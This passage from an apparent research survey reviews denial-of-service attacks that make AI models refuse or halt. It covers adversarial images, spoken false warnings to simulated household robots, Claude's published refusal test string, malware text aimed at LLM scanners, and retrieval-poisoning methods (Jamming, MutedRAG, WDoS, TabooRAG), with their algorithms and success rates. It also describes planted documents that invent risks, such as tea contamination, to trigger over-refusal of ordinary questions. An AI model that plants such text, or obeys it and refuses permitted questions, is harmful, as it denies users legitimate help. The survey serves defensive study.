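These refusals probably don't come from safety training. The search pushes the model toward one of ten stock apologies, and its objective has nothing to do with danger. The same search could presumably push the model toward some other sentence. Pictures of celebrities' faces produced the most refusals, which is the one hint that safety training plays a part. Shao and colleagues suspect that it has made models more likely to refuse images of faces, but they did not test this.

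An altered picture almost never worked on a model that wasn't included in the search. The highest rate the researchers highlight is 8%, on Qwen-VL-Chat. They expected and wanted this result, because their imagined attacker is an AI company that posts altered pictures online to make its competitors' products look bad while its own keeps working. They attribute this poor transfer to differences between the models' projectors, since all four models use the same general type of vision encoder.

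But the same property undermines the scenario, because the attacker needs the competitors' parameters. Companies such as OpenAI and Google, which the paper names as examples of such competitors, keep the parameters of their main models secret. The attack does extend to more models when they are included in the search. Pictures optimised for three models at once made them refuse 80 to 90% of the time, but the test used only ten pairs, and the fourth model never refused.

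The countermeasures tested all reduced accuracy. Adding random noise to every picture weakened the attack but lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 92% to about 80%. Cleaning pictures with a second model, a method called DiffPure, lowered it to 78% and made answers up to 13% slower. Training the model on altered pictures still left a refusal rate of around 60%.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) finds that an image can raise refusals without any optimisation. It compares how models respond to the same text prompts with no image and with a blank one, using 100 prompts at each of several levels of sensitivity. The blank image had no effect on neutral instructions, but it greatly increased refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound toxic. The image seems to make models stricter about borderline requests without making them more cautious in general, so an attacker could use it to block questions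 that were already close to being refused, but not ordinary ones.

### False warnings that halt robots

Altered images can also stop robots. An earlier attack, FreezeVLA, used them to make the model controlling a robot end its output early, which paralysed the robot 76.2% of the time. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) contrast this with their own much simpler attack, which needs no optimisation or access to the model. The attacker plays a short spoken warning near the robot, for example through a hidden loudspeaker. Speech recognition adds the warning to the model's prompt as text, and the model halts the robot as it would in a real emergency.

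The test used a simulated household robot. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, a task such as fetching a bottle, the conversation so far and a transcript of the microphone audio. It then chose one of 25 actions, which included moving, picking something up, stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The four models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The 15 attack phrases were short orders to stop or reports of a hazard, in English or Chinese.

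The researchers put the operator's commands in the same transcript as the background sound, in that transcript with a label identifying the speaker, or in separate typed text. False warnings stopped the robot least often when the commands were typed, in 2.2 to 3.9% of trials, compared with 4.9 to 14.0% in the other two modes. This suggests that models give less weight to a microphone transcript when it doesn't contain the operator's commands. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the false warning in the typed-text mode stayed in the transcript or moved into the typed message. If it moved, the result would mean something different.

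Direct orders to stop halted the robot more often than reports of danger did. The strongest order halted it in 33.9% of trials across all models and conditions, while most hazard reports did so in less than 5%. The exception was a report of an overheating motor, at 10.9%. Steinberg and Gal explain that a model can check the camera image for a spill or a child but can't see a motor's temperature. This explanation is incomplete at best, because a gas leak is also invisible and that report halted the robot in only 3.8% of trials.

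Combining different warnings was more effective than repeating the same one. GPT-5 Nano stopped in 64.6% of trials when it received one of the six strongest phrases, 69.4% when it received the same phrase twice, and 96.7% when it received two different phrases. Steinberg and Gal think that models treat separate warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency, which is what safety engineers want from a system with several sensors. They describe variety as two to four times as effective as repetition, but in this comparison the advantage ranged from almost nothing for Gemini to about twofold for Qwen.

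The study also tests seven system prompts. The paper calls them all defences, although one is a baseline that tells the model to trust what it hears. The others tell the model to distrust all audio, obey only registered voices, wait for at least three warnings within five seconds, look for confirmation in the picture, slow down instead of stopping, or reason through a four-step check. The researchers compared the prompts using the five strongest phrases. They counted complete stops and also measured the disruption success rate, which includes those stops, false alarms to people, and pauses in which the robot only acknowledges the warning. The table gives both measures for the baseline and the two prompts that prevented the most stops on average.

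| Model | Trust audio: stopped | Trust audio: any disruption | Distrust audio: stopped | Distrust audio: any disruption | Wait for three warnings: stopped | Wait for three warnings: any disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 77.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.4% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% |
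| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 96.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% | 6.0% | 87.0% |

Some of the other defences made the models stop more often. Telling InternVL to look for confirmation in the picture raised its stop rate from 45% to 71%. Telling Qwen to obey only registered voices raised its stop rate from 84% to 94%, and a model that receives only a transcript cannot check a voice.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it, and Qwen is their clearest example. When told to distrust audio, it rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it replied that it had heard the warning and would ignore it. The 98% disruption rate in the table overstates the attack's effect. After subtracting the disruption that occurred without an attack, the researchers attribute only 31.5 percentage points to the false warnings, which implies that Qwen was already disrupting its own task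 about two-thirds of the time. This doesn't quite fit the 59.8% they give elsewhere as Qwen's highest rate without an attack. An acknowledgement also takes up only one of the robot's steps, so an attacker would have to keep playing warnings to do as much damage as a stop. Gemini had a disruption rate of just 5% under the same prompt.

More seriously, a robot that ignores false warnings also ignores real ones. When prompted to distrust audio, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. This follows partly from the set-up. If a real warning and a false one produce the same transcript, a rule based only on the transcript must treat them alike, and they could be distinguished only by using the image.

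Refusal training probably plays a smaller role in these halts than in the other attacks on text. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen whose weights somebody had edited to remove the directions associated with safety training, much as Arditi and colleagues did with Llama 2. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. The comparison is imperfect because the edited model disrupted its task in 65 to 95% of trials even without an attack. Still, if refusal training caused the halts, removing those directions should have reduced them. It is more likely that models learn from ordinary text and instructions that people stop when somebody shouts "stop".

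The study tested the attack only in simulation, not on a physical robot, and mostly on single decisions. In four-turn conversations without a defence, Qwen stopped in 87.0% of the turns with a false warning, compared with 28.2% for isolated decisions, so the single-decision tests may understate the problem.

### Cases in deployed services

The best-documented way to make a commercial model refuse is a test string that Anthropic published in its developer documentation. The string made Claude refuse, so that programmers could check how their software handled a refusal. Anthropic warned that refusals would continue until the software removed or changed the part of the conversation that had caused the first one. Anyone who could get the string into Claude's input could therefore use it as a blocking attack.

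The blogger Aphyr, annoyed by machine-written spam, put the string on every page of his site. His screenshot shows Claude pausing a chat after he asked about one of the pages, with a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the chat. The string didn't always work, because Claude ignored it in some kinds of formatting and often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one. clawtom (2026) describes a more hostile use in *The Refusal String Attack*, a self-reported account in a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent. According to the post, somebody placed the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and every scheduled session that fetched the page then ended.

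Frichette points out in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string could also get in through support tickets, program logs or a shared chat, and that one copy in a stored conversation could block every later reply. He adds that Anthropic had fixed the behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer works. Claude's service was reacting to a fixed code regardless of the surrounding content, so the refusals were never really false positives. The security researcher Olejnik notes that such reserved strings trigger refusals predictably, while text on dangerous subjects does so less reliably, depending on the provider's policy and the context.

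Malware authors have also used text about dangerous subjects to trigger refusals. Many software teams have a language model inspect new packages before they install them. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) describes a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The file opened with a passage that resembled a request about classified weapons documents, followed by the malicious code. Earlier malware had tried to persuade scanners that a file was safe, but this passage only had to make the model refuse before it reported anything. The malware would then get through if the scanning software treated a missing answer as a clean result.

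Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude refused in every setting he tried, including its chatbot, API and coding agent. Gemini refused through the API, but its chatbot caught the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole file and identified both the malware and the planted passage. In some of the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis before a guardrail replaced it with a refusal. This is good evidence that the model had understood the file and that the guardrail caused the refusal. He doesn't say how often he repeated each test, and he expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

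The passage worked on commercial services, but Cohen names no company whose scanner it defeated. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis that shows the same limit. The spyware's forbidden text sat in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, and conventional malware detection, which doesn't use a language model, still worked.

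Some newer services pass flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that automated classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for subjects such as offensive cybersecurity and much of biology, and that a flagged request may go to an Opus model instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The user sees a notice and usually still gets an answer. Software that uses Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal unless its developer has set up the switch.

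These classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results and files. Anthropic acknowledges that content the user didn't type can trigger a block, so an attacker could cause one by planting text in a web page or file. After a block, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation, and if the user switches back while the flagged material is still there, the classifier may flag it again. Anthropic also charges users for some refusals that arrive before any output, a rule it adopted to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

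Users could not always see the switching. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 that affected work on developing advanced language models. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. A later Fortune article (2026) quoted Anthropic's promise to show users every such switch and to return a reason for each refusal through the API.

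OpenAI's safeguards can affect more than one conversation. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers send suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2, and may occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. The checks applied to whole accounts, although OpenAI planned to move most of them to individual requests. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. For later cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews flagged activity. Someone who could trigger these checks with planted text might block a user from the model for much longer than one question. However, both companies describe false positives as accidents, and neither reports an attacker causing them on purpose.

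## Documents that stop a retrieval system from answering

A blocking document must both get retrieved and prevent an answer, and these requirements conflict. A document ranks highly by resembling the question, but the text that causes a refusal usually has little to do with the question, so adding it tends to lower the document's rank.

Three attacks published in 2024 and 2025 join a copy of the user's question to a passage that causes the model to refuse. Jamming uses a search program to find that passage by trial and error, MutedRAG uses an openly dangerous request, and WDoS uses a false safety warning. All three appeared effective in their original tests, but each worked less well when Li and colleagues tried them on newer models in 2026.

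### Getting into the prompt

Shafran and colleagues begin each document with the exact question, a technique they took from PoisonedRAG. A copy of the question has the same vector as the question, so it pulls the document's vector toward the question's, whichever embedding model the system uses. Even with 50 tokens of unrelated text after the question, the documents ranked among the top five more than 97% of the time, in collections of millions of documents. They ranked first for 82% of the questions on Natural Questions (NQ) and 50% on MS-MARCO.

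A planted document also takes the place of a genuine one, which might have contained the answer. To measure this effect, the researchers gave the models four genuine documents instead of five. Llama 2 7B then failed on 10% of the questions it had answered before, Mistral 7B on 5% and Vicuna 7B on none. They also planted documents that contained only the question. These blocked 17 to 20% of questions on Llama 2, 7 to 10% on Mistral and none on Vicuna. Small changes to the retrieved documents are evidently enough to stop Llama 2 from answering some questions, which accounts for part of the success of any attack on it.

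### Jamming: searching for words that produce a refusal

In a jamming attack, the attacker first chooses a refusal for the system to imitate. Shafran and colleagues used three refusals, each with a different stated reason: the documents don't contain enough information, an answer could encourage harm, and an answer would be false or misleading.

The blocking text starts as a row of 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the search program picks one of the 50 positions at random and draws 32 random tokens to put there. It adds each of the 32 versions to the collection in turn, asks the target system the question and records the reply. The attacker's own embedding model then turns the replies into vectors, and the program keeps the version *b*\* whose reply comes closest to the chosen refusal:

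$$b^* = \underset{b}{\arg\max}\;\; \text{sim}\big(E(A_b),\, E(R)\big)$$

Here *A*_b is the system's reply when the collection contains version *b*, *R* is the refusal, *E* is the attacker's embedding model and sim is cosine similarity. The comparison includes the current version, so the text stays the same if no replacement improves on it.

Suppose a user asks whether a hotel is quiet at night, and the reply "Yes, guests describe it as quiet" has a similarity of 0.2 to the refusal. If replacing one token changes the reply to "The reviews say little about noise", with a similarity of 0.4, the program keeps the new token and continues from there. The program can therefore detect progress even if the model is still answering.

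The program needs only the text of the replies, and more access might not have helped much. The researchers also tried a genetic algorithm from AutoDAN, a jailbreaking method, on 20 questions. It blocked 35 to 55% of the questions when it scored candidates by the probability of the refusal, which requires access to the model's internals, and 35 to 50% when it used the similarity of the replies instead. The top results differ by only one question, so the two scoring methods worked about equally well.

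The search needed 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions to the target. This took around 20 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on the researchers' own hardware. It could take far longer on a public website, because the system has to index each version of the document before the attacker can test it. If the system re-indexed once an hour, 5,000 versions would take about seven months. The attacker could run the search on a private copy instead, but jamming documents seldom work on a model other than the one they were made for.

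The researchers tested six open models on all 12 combinations of two datasets, two embedding models and the three refusals. The search blocked 58 to 72% of questions on Llama 2 7B and 28 to 45% on Mistral 7B, the hardest to block. Results varied most on Llama 3.1 8B, from 44 to 73%. Each test started with 100 questions, but Llama 3.1 couldn't answer 30 to 51 of them even without an attack, so its figures are less precise. The researchers also ran a shortened search directly against commercial models, with only ten questions for each. It blocked three on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o.

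Success rates showed no clear trend as the blocking text grew from 10 to 100 tokens, probably because the search changed only about 6 tokens in the shortest texts and 12 in the longest, and left the rest as exclamation marks. Planting three separately optimised documents instead of one lowered the success rate from 66% to 46% on Llama 2 7B and from 47% to 28% on Mistral. Each of the three worked about equally well alone, so they seem to have interfered with each other.

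### Simpler ways to write the blocking text

Shafran and colleagues compared the search with two methods that need no access to the target. One is a plain prompt injection, which tells the model to ignore the other documents and reply with the chosen refusal. For the other, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the refusal and asked it to write a passage of about 30 words that would lead a model to answer the question with that refusal. The table shows the share of NQ questions each method blocked for the "no information" and "unsafe" refusals, using Contriever, one of the two embedding models.

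| Model | Search: no information | Search: unsafe | Instruction: no information | Instruction: unsafe | Model-written: no information | Model-written: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 68% | 87% | 80% | 47% | 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 56% | 87% | 61% | 47% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 73% | 73% | 47% | 53% | 33% |
| Vicuna 7B | 45% | 51% | 77% | 82% | 28% | 19% |
| Vicuna 13B | 50% | 42% | 86% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
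| Mistral 7B | 34% | 45% | 82% | 21% | 29% | 19% |

The plain instruction worked best when the attacker used it to request a "no information" reply, which the operator's prompt template already prescribed for missing information. When the attacker requested a safety refusal instead, the instruction's success rate on Mistral fell from 82% to 21%. On MS-MARCO, the search did slightly better than the instruction on average.

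The choice of target refusal hardly affected the search's success rate. Across the six models in the table, the search blocked 53% of questions on average when the target was "no information", 56% for "unsafe" and 52% for "misleading". One likely reason is that the search stops as soon as "I don't know" appears in a reply, whatever the target. A search for a safety refusal can therefore succeed by getting the model to respond as if the documents lack the answer. This weakens the idea that jamming works by triggering safety training, because the success rates don't distinguish between the kinds of refusal users received.

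The model-written passages blocked the fewest questions. They read naturally and mostly contain no commands, but they tend to assert only that the answer is unavailable. For a question about who owns a Las Vegas hotel, GPT-4 wrote that the ownership was complex and often undisclosed. That gives a model little reason to ignore another document that names the owner. Using Claude 3 Opus to write the passages instead cut the average success rate in half. For the same question, it described the hotel's rooms and restaurants. GPT-4 sometimes refused to write passages intended to cause a safety refusal.

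The search has an advantage over the instruction because it doesn't rely on the model obeying commands in a document, which developers have been training models to ignore. But the search produces gibberish, which a filter can easily detect.

### MutedRAG: planting a request the model will refuse

In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) replaced the search with an openly harmful request that almost any safety-trained model refuses, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Their attack, MutedRAG, plants requests taken from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful behaviours. The attacker never has to contact the target system or run a language model.

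A model that finds the harmful request among documents about a hotel may ignore it and tell the user about the hotel. In MutedRAG, Suo and colleagues therefore surround the request with text that tells the model to drop the original question and treat the harmful request as the new one. The attack works only if the model follows this instruction and then refuses the harmful request, so that the user who asked about the hotel gets a refusal.

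When the attacker doesn't know which retriever the system uses, they start each document with a copy of one question, as in jamming. The table shows how many questions this version of the attack blocked. The tests covered 4,232 questions from HotpotQA, 2,995 from NQ and 6,070 from MS-MARCO, so chance has little effect on the results.

| Model | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97.1% | 68.7% | 58.4% |
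| Llama 2 13B | 90.9% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 95.4% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.7% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Vicuna 33B | 64.7% | 32.5% | 25.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.7% | 68.6% | 44.8% |
| Gemini | 91.4% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 25.4% | 24.6% |

HotpotQA was by far the easiest dataset to attack, but success still depended on the planted text. A version of PoisonedRAG designed to cause refusals blocked 1.6% of the HotpotQA questions on GPT-4, compared with 79.3% for MutedRAG. The researchers counted "I don't know" as a success along with explicit safety refusals, so the totals don't establish how often a harmful request triggered a safety refusal.

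GPT-4 and Vicuna 33B resisted the attack better than smaller or older models in their families. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 and Gemini give more weight to the user's question than to the planted text. If so, the attack should weaken as models get better at prioritizing the question.

If the attacker knows the retriever, one document can cover several questions. The attacker groups questions with similar vectors and uses a program to build one opening for each group. The program works word by word, choosing words that bring the document closer to the group's questions while keeping the text fairly fluent. On HotpotQA, 785 documents reached the prompt for about 98% of the 4,232 questions, or more than five questions each. On MS-MARCO, 2,498 documents reached the prompt for only about 43% of the 6,070 questions, or roughly one each. The attacker therefore needs fewer documents when more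 of the targeted questions resemble each other.

### WDoS: a false safety warning

*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on retrieval systems presented at the ACL conference, argues that earlier blocking texts fail for two reasons. Some systems filter retrieved documents before passing them to the model, and the filter discards a bare refusal because it doesn't help answer the question. Subtler texts may get through the filter, but the model then trusts the genuine documents around them instead.

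White denial of service (WDoS) fills in a fixed template for each question to produce text that looks like a safety warning. The text quotes the user's question so that the retriever will select it. It also contains a claim that the other documents are badly distorted, an instruction for the model to refuse for safety reasons and, in case the filter is a language model, a request to keep the warning intact.

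The earlier BadRAG attack used a similar claim, that all the documents were private. Shafran and colleagues found that a single document with this claim was completely ineffective. WDoS adds a direct order to refuse. Its claim gives the model a reason to obey that order and to distrust documents that contain the answer.

Liang and colleagues wrote 100 questions about Chinese news articles from August and September 2024 and tested eight models. They found that the warning made systems more likely to refuse even when the prompt contained good evidence. It worked best when they inserted it into the final prompt, after retrieval and filtering. The smaller models were generally more resistant than DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT models, and the Chinese model Baichuan 13B was the most resistant. The researchers suspect that powerful models are more sensitive to such attacks. Another possible explanation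 is that powerful models follow instructions more reliably, including planted ones.

The set-up favoured the attack in two ways. The model received the warning alongside only one genuine passage, instead of the usual four. The warning was also easy to retrieve, because the collection for each question held only about eight genuine passages besides it. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the warning would be retrieved from a collection of millions.

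### How the attacks fared on newer models

Li and colleagues re-ran the three attacks to compare them with their own attack, TabooRAG, which makes an ordinary question look risky. They used nine models, of which Llama 3 8B was the oldest and GPT-5.2 was among the newest. Each system retrieved five documents, and the attacker could plant one.

They also repeated every test with a filter on uploads. Prompt-Guard-86M, a small Meta classifier that detects injected instructions, checked each new document, and the system indexed only those that passed. The table gives the share of NQ questions that each attack blocked without and with the filter.

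| Model | Jamming | Jamming, screened | MutedRAG | MutedRAG, screened | WDoS | WDoS, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.7% | 5.8% | 74.8% | 12.2% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 49.4% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 3.6% | 38.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% | 12.4% | 43.1% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.8% | 0.3% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.8% | 2.2% | 13.1% | 2.2% | 38.0% | 1.5% |
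| Qwen3.5 35B | 25.3% | 7.7% | 15.2% | 4.8% | 35.2% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.7% | 8.3% | 19.5% | 3.4% | 37.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.6% | 5.7% | 11.4% | 4.9% | 35.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The declines on newer models are probably real. Researchers have little incentive to make competing attacks perform well when they re-run them, but the results on Llama 3 8B suggest that these versions were faithful. Jamming blocked 63.7% of questions on that model, compared with 63 to 73% in the original tests on the similar Llama 3.1 8B. MutedRAG blocked 74.8%, slightly more than it originally did on Llama 2 7B. Its documents also reached the prompt about as often as before, for roughly 94% of NQ questions and 82% of MS-MARCO questions.

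A blocking document has to reach the prompt and then stop the model from answering. The next table separates these two tasks for GPT-5.2. The last column divides the share of questions blocked by the share for which the document reached the prompt, on the assumption that a document can block a question only when the model sees it.

| Attack | Dataset | Reached the prompt | Blocked | Blocked when in the prompt |
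|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | NQ | 96.3% | 21.5% | 22% |
| Jamming | MS-MARCO | 89.5% | 19.5% | 22% |
| Jamming | HotpotQA | 98.5% | 25.2% | 26% |
| MutedRAG | NQ | 94.4% | 5.6% | 6% |
| MutedRAG | MS-MARCO | 81.7% | 2.0% | 2% |
| MutedRAG | HotpotQA | 100.0% | 4.6% | 5% |
| WDoS | NQ | 36.1% | 25.0% | 69% |
| WDoS | MS-MARCO | 16.3% | 8.5% | 52% |
| WDoS | HotpotQA | 100.0% | 87.7% | 88% |

MutedRAG almost never prevented an answer. GPT-5.2's prompt nearly always contained a dangerous request, but the model nearly always answered the user's question anyway. Newer models are no more willing to explain how to build a bomb, so they probably no longer treat a question in a document as one to answer. Li and colleagues point out that developers now train models to distinguish the user's instructions from other text in the context. Openly harmful text is therefore a poor trigger for refusals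 when it is unrelated to the question. This agrees with Sullutrone and colleagues, who found low refusal rates for question answering with religious texts.

Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. In five of the open models, Li and colleagues measured where prompts containing each attack fell along the refusal direction, compared with plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, many of the MutedRAG prompts fell near or among the harmful requests. On the four newer models, they moved toward the harmless requests.

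On GPT-5.2, MutedRAG's documents displaced a genuine document almost every time but blocked no more than 5.6% of questions. Losing one genuine document therefore can't explain much of the other attacks' success on that model.

Jamming declined too, but less. It still blocked about a fifth to a quarter of the questions on GPT-5.2, and a model's age doesn't fully predict the result. Ministral 3 8B, released in December 2025, lost 49.4% of its NQ answers, while the older Gemma 3 12B lost 21.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to more capable models ignoring meaningless text. This would also hamper the search, because if a model gives the same answer whatever random tokens follow the question, all the versions get the same score and the program has no basis for choosing among them.

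Screening reduced jamming further, usually to below 10%, although the random tokens contain no instruction. The classifier presumably also reacts to gibberish, since many jailbreaks contain it. But screening wasn't reliable, and on Gemma 3 12B with HotpotQA it only lowered the jamming success rate from 23.1% to 22.7%.

WDoS had the opposite problem to MutedRAG. GPT-5.2 refused more than half the time on every dataset when it received the warning, but the retriever seldom selected the warning on NQ and MS-MARCO. The WDoS template adds a lot of text about safety and distortion to the question, which probably makes the document's vector less similar to the question's. The differences between datasets may be due to question length, since the quoted question makes up the largest share of the document on HotpotQA, where questions are typically longest, and the smallest on MS-MARCO, where they are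 typically shortest. The original benchmark would not have revealed this weakness, because the retriever had only about nine passages to choose from.

On HotpotQA, the warning always reached GPT-5.2, and WDoS blocked 87.7% of the questions. Like the model's other HotpotQA results, that percentage is based on few questions, but WDoS also blocked between 82% and 99% of the other eight models' answers. Training models to ignore instructions in documents has therefore not worked against every instruction. The same models that ignored MutedRAG's instruction to switch to a dangerous topic mostly followed WDoS's instruction to refuse, which came with a plausible reason.

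With screening, WDoS blocked none of the NQ or HotpotQA questions on GPT-5.2 and 1.3% of those from MS-MARCO. Its highest rate across all 27 combinations of model and dataset was 10.2%. The order to refuse makes the document effective, but it is probably also what the classifier recognises. Measurements along the refusal direction suggest that WDoS depends little on safety training, even though its text mentions safety. On the newer open models, prompts containing the warning moved toward the harmless requests, as MutedRAG's did, yet these models refused almost every HotpotQA question under the attack. The models appear to have followed an instruction to refuse without treating the question as dangerous.

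## Documents that present an ordinary question as a risk

WDoS instructs a model to refuse, and a filter can recognise the instruction. TabooRAG, an attack by Li and colleagues, plants a document that contains no such instruction. The document reads like an encyclopedia entry or legal notice about the subject of the question, but it describes an invented danger, prejudice or legal restriction connected with that subject. When the model receives the document with the question, it treats an answer as potentially harmful and refuses.

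One of the paper's examples is the question "What tea brands are safe?" The planted document described invented investigations into contaminated and counterfeit tea. It presented naming safe brands as a hazard in itself, because a recommendation could falsely reassure buyers. A model that relies on this document could refuse an everyday shopping question on safety grounds.

Earlier results may not apply to this attack. Sensitive religious texts seldom made models refuse questions, and MutedRAG's dangerous requests hardly affected newer models, but neither kind of text suggested that answering the user's own question would cause harm. Li and colleagues expected over-refusal to be much more likely when the document and the question are about the same thing and look risky together.

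The difference from WDoS is smaller than it first appears. A TabooRAG document contains no command, but the model that writes it has to present the question as one that can't be answered or discussed. Stating that a rule forbids an answer comes close to telling the target model not to answer. The target may be applying its own safety criteria to the invented facts, or it may be obeying the invented rule. Activation measurements on five open models favour the explanation that the target applies its own criteria, since TabooRAG shifted the activations of all five toward refusal.

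### Preparing the document on a surrogate

The attacker never contacts the target, so they develop the documents entirely in an imitation retrieval system. GPT-5.2 writes the documents and judges the replies. DeepSeek V3.2 stands in for the target's model, and the documents must make it refuse. One of OpenAI's embedding models ranks the documents, whereas the target systems in the experiments used Contriever.

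The attacker can't see which genuine documents the target will retrieve, so GPT-5.2 first invents some. In the standard set-up, it writes two documents that answer the question directly and two on the same topic that don't answer it. For the tea question, two might recommend brands and two might discuss tea in general. The answers don't have to be true, because they are only used to test whether the blocking document still causes a refusal when another document answers the question.

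GPT-5.2 then drafts the blocking document around one of three kinds of risk: physical harm (threats to people's safety), social bias (hatred, discrimination and stereotypes) or compliance risk (legal liability, copyright and harmful misinformation). Li and colleagues chose these categories because most developers' safety rules include them. The draft opens by rewording the question, which helps it rank, and supports the invented risk with specific details in a neutral style.

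Each draft has to pass a ranking test. Let *q* be the question, *d*_t the draft in round *t*, *D*_t the set of five documents that includes the draft, and *s* the cosine similarity between the vectors of a question and a document. The draft passes if

$$\big|\{d \in D_t : s(q,d) > s(q,d_t)\}\big| < \tau$$

The left side counts the documents that are more similar to the question than the draft is. The researchers set *τ* to 3, so at most two documents may rank higher. Suppose the draft has a similarity of 0.71 and the four competing documents have 0.80, 0.74, 0.65 and 0.60. Two of them rank higher, so the draft passes. If the third document had 0.72 instead of 0.65, the draft would fail and GPT-5.2 would have to write another.

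A draft that passes goes to the surrogate with the question and the four competing documents, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the surrogate's reply is a refusal. The attack accepts the draft only if it passes both tests:

$$V(d_t) = \mathbb{1}_{\text{rank}}(d_t) \;\wedge\; \mathbb{1}_{\text{refusal}}(d_t)$$

Each term on the right is true if the draft passed that test, and *V* is true only if both are. The same two conditions define a successful attack on the target, but here the attacker can check them privately. The finished document still has to meet both in the target system, which has a different retriever, genuine documents and usually a different language model.

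A draft fails if it ranks too low or if the surrogate answers anyway. GPT-5.2 then tries again, up to a limit of 20 drafts. For each new attempt, it receives the two most recent drafts, the reason each failed, and the names of all the approaches that have failed on this question.

The program stores each approach that works in a library, with a name, a short description and a profile of the question it blocked. The profile records the topic, what the user wants to know and a few generic keywords. For example, the profile of "When did Lothair II's mother die?" describes a history question that asks for a specific date. For each new question, the program finds the ten entries with the most similar profiles and gives them to GPT-5.2, which may use one or try something new. The library starts empty, so after one pass through all the questions, the program retries the ones it failed to block,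 using the fuller library.

A refusal may reveal more about the attack here than in other blocking attacks. If the model says it can't recommend tea because of a contamination investigation, it repeats a false claim that the user could look up.

### How often models refused

Li and colleagues tested TabooRAG in the same set-up as the older attacks, with nine target models, 200 questions from each of the three datasets and one planted document per question. They repeated the whole test five times with the same questions, and the table gives the average share of questions blocked.

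| Model | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.6% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 69.6% | 50.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.1% | 46.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.2% | 56.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 69.3% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |

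The mean of the 27 results is 66.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the surrogate, so the attacker had already tested the documents on it. Without that model the mean is 64.8%, so the attack lost little effectiveness on models it hadn't been tested on.

Newer models resisted TabooRAG no better than older ones, although they had mostly withstood MutedRAG, and jamming had worked less well on them. Llama 3 8B, the oldest of the nine models, was among the hardest to block, and GPT-5.2 was the easiest. However, newer models were not consistently easier to block. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released after GPT-5.2, lost about as many answers as Ministral 3 8B.

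GPT-5.2's results may be high partly because GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents. When the researchers had Qwen3 32B write them instead, the overall mean hardly changed, at 64.2%. But GPT-5.2's average over the three datasets fell from 79.8% to 61.9%, the largest fall of any model, and Qwen3 32B's rose from 58.5% to 66.9%, the largest rise. Perhaps a model is especially influenced by its own writing, or is better at producing content that triggers refusals in models like itself. With only two writers tested, the pattern could also be chance. The 94.5% on HotpotQA fell to 69.2% when Qwen3 32B wrote the documents, so it is a poor summary of how well the attack works.

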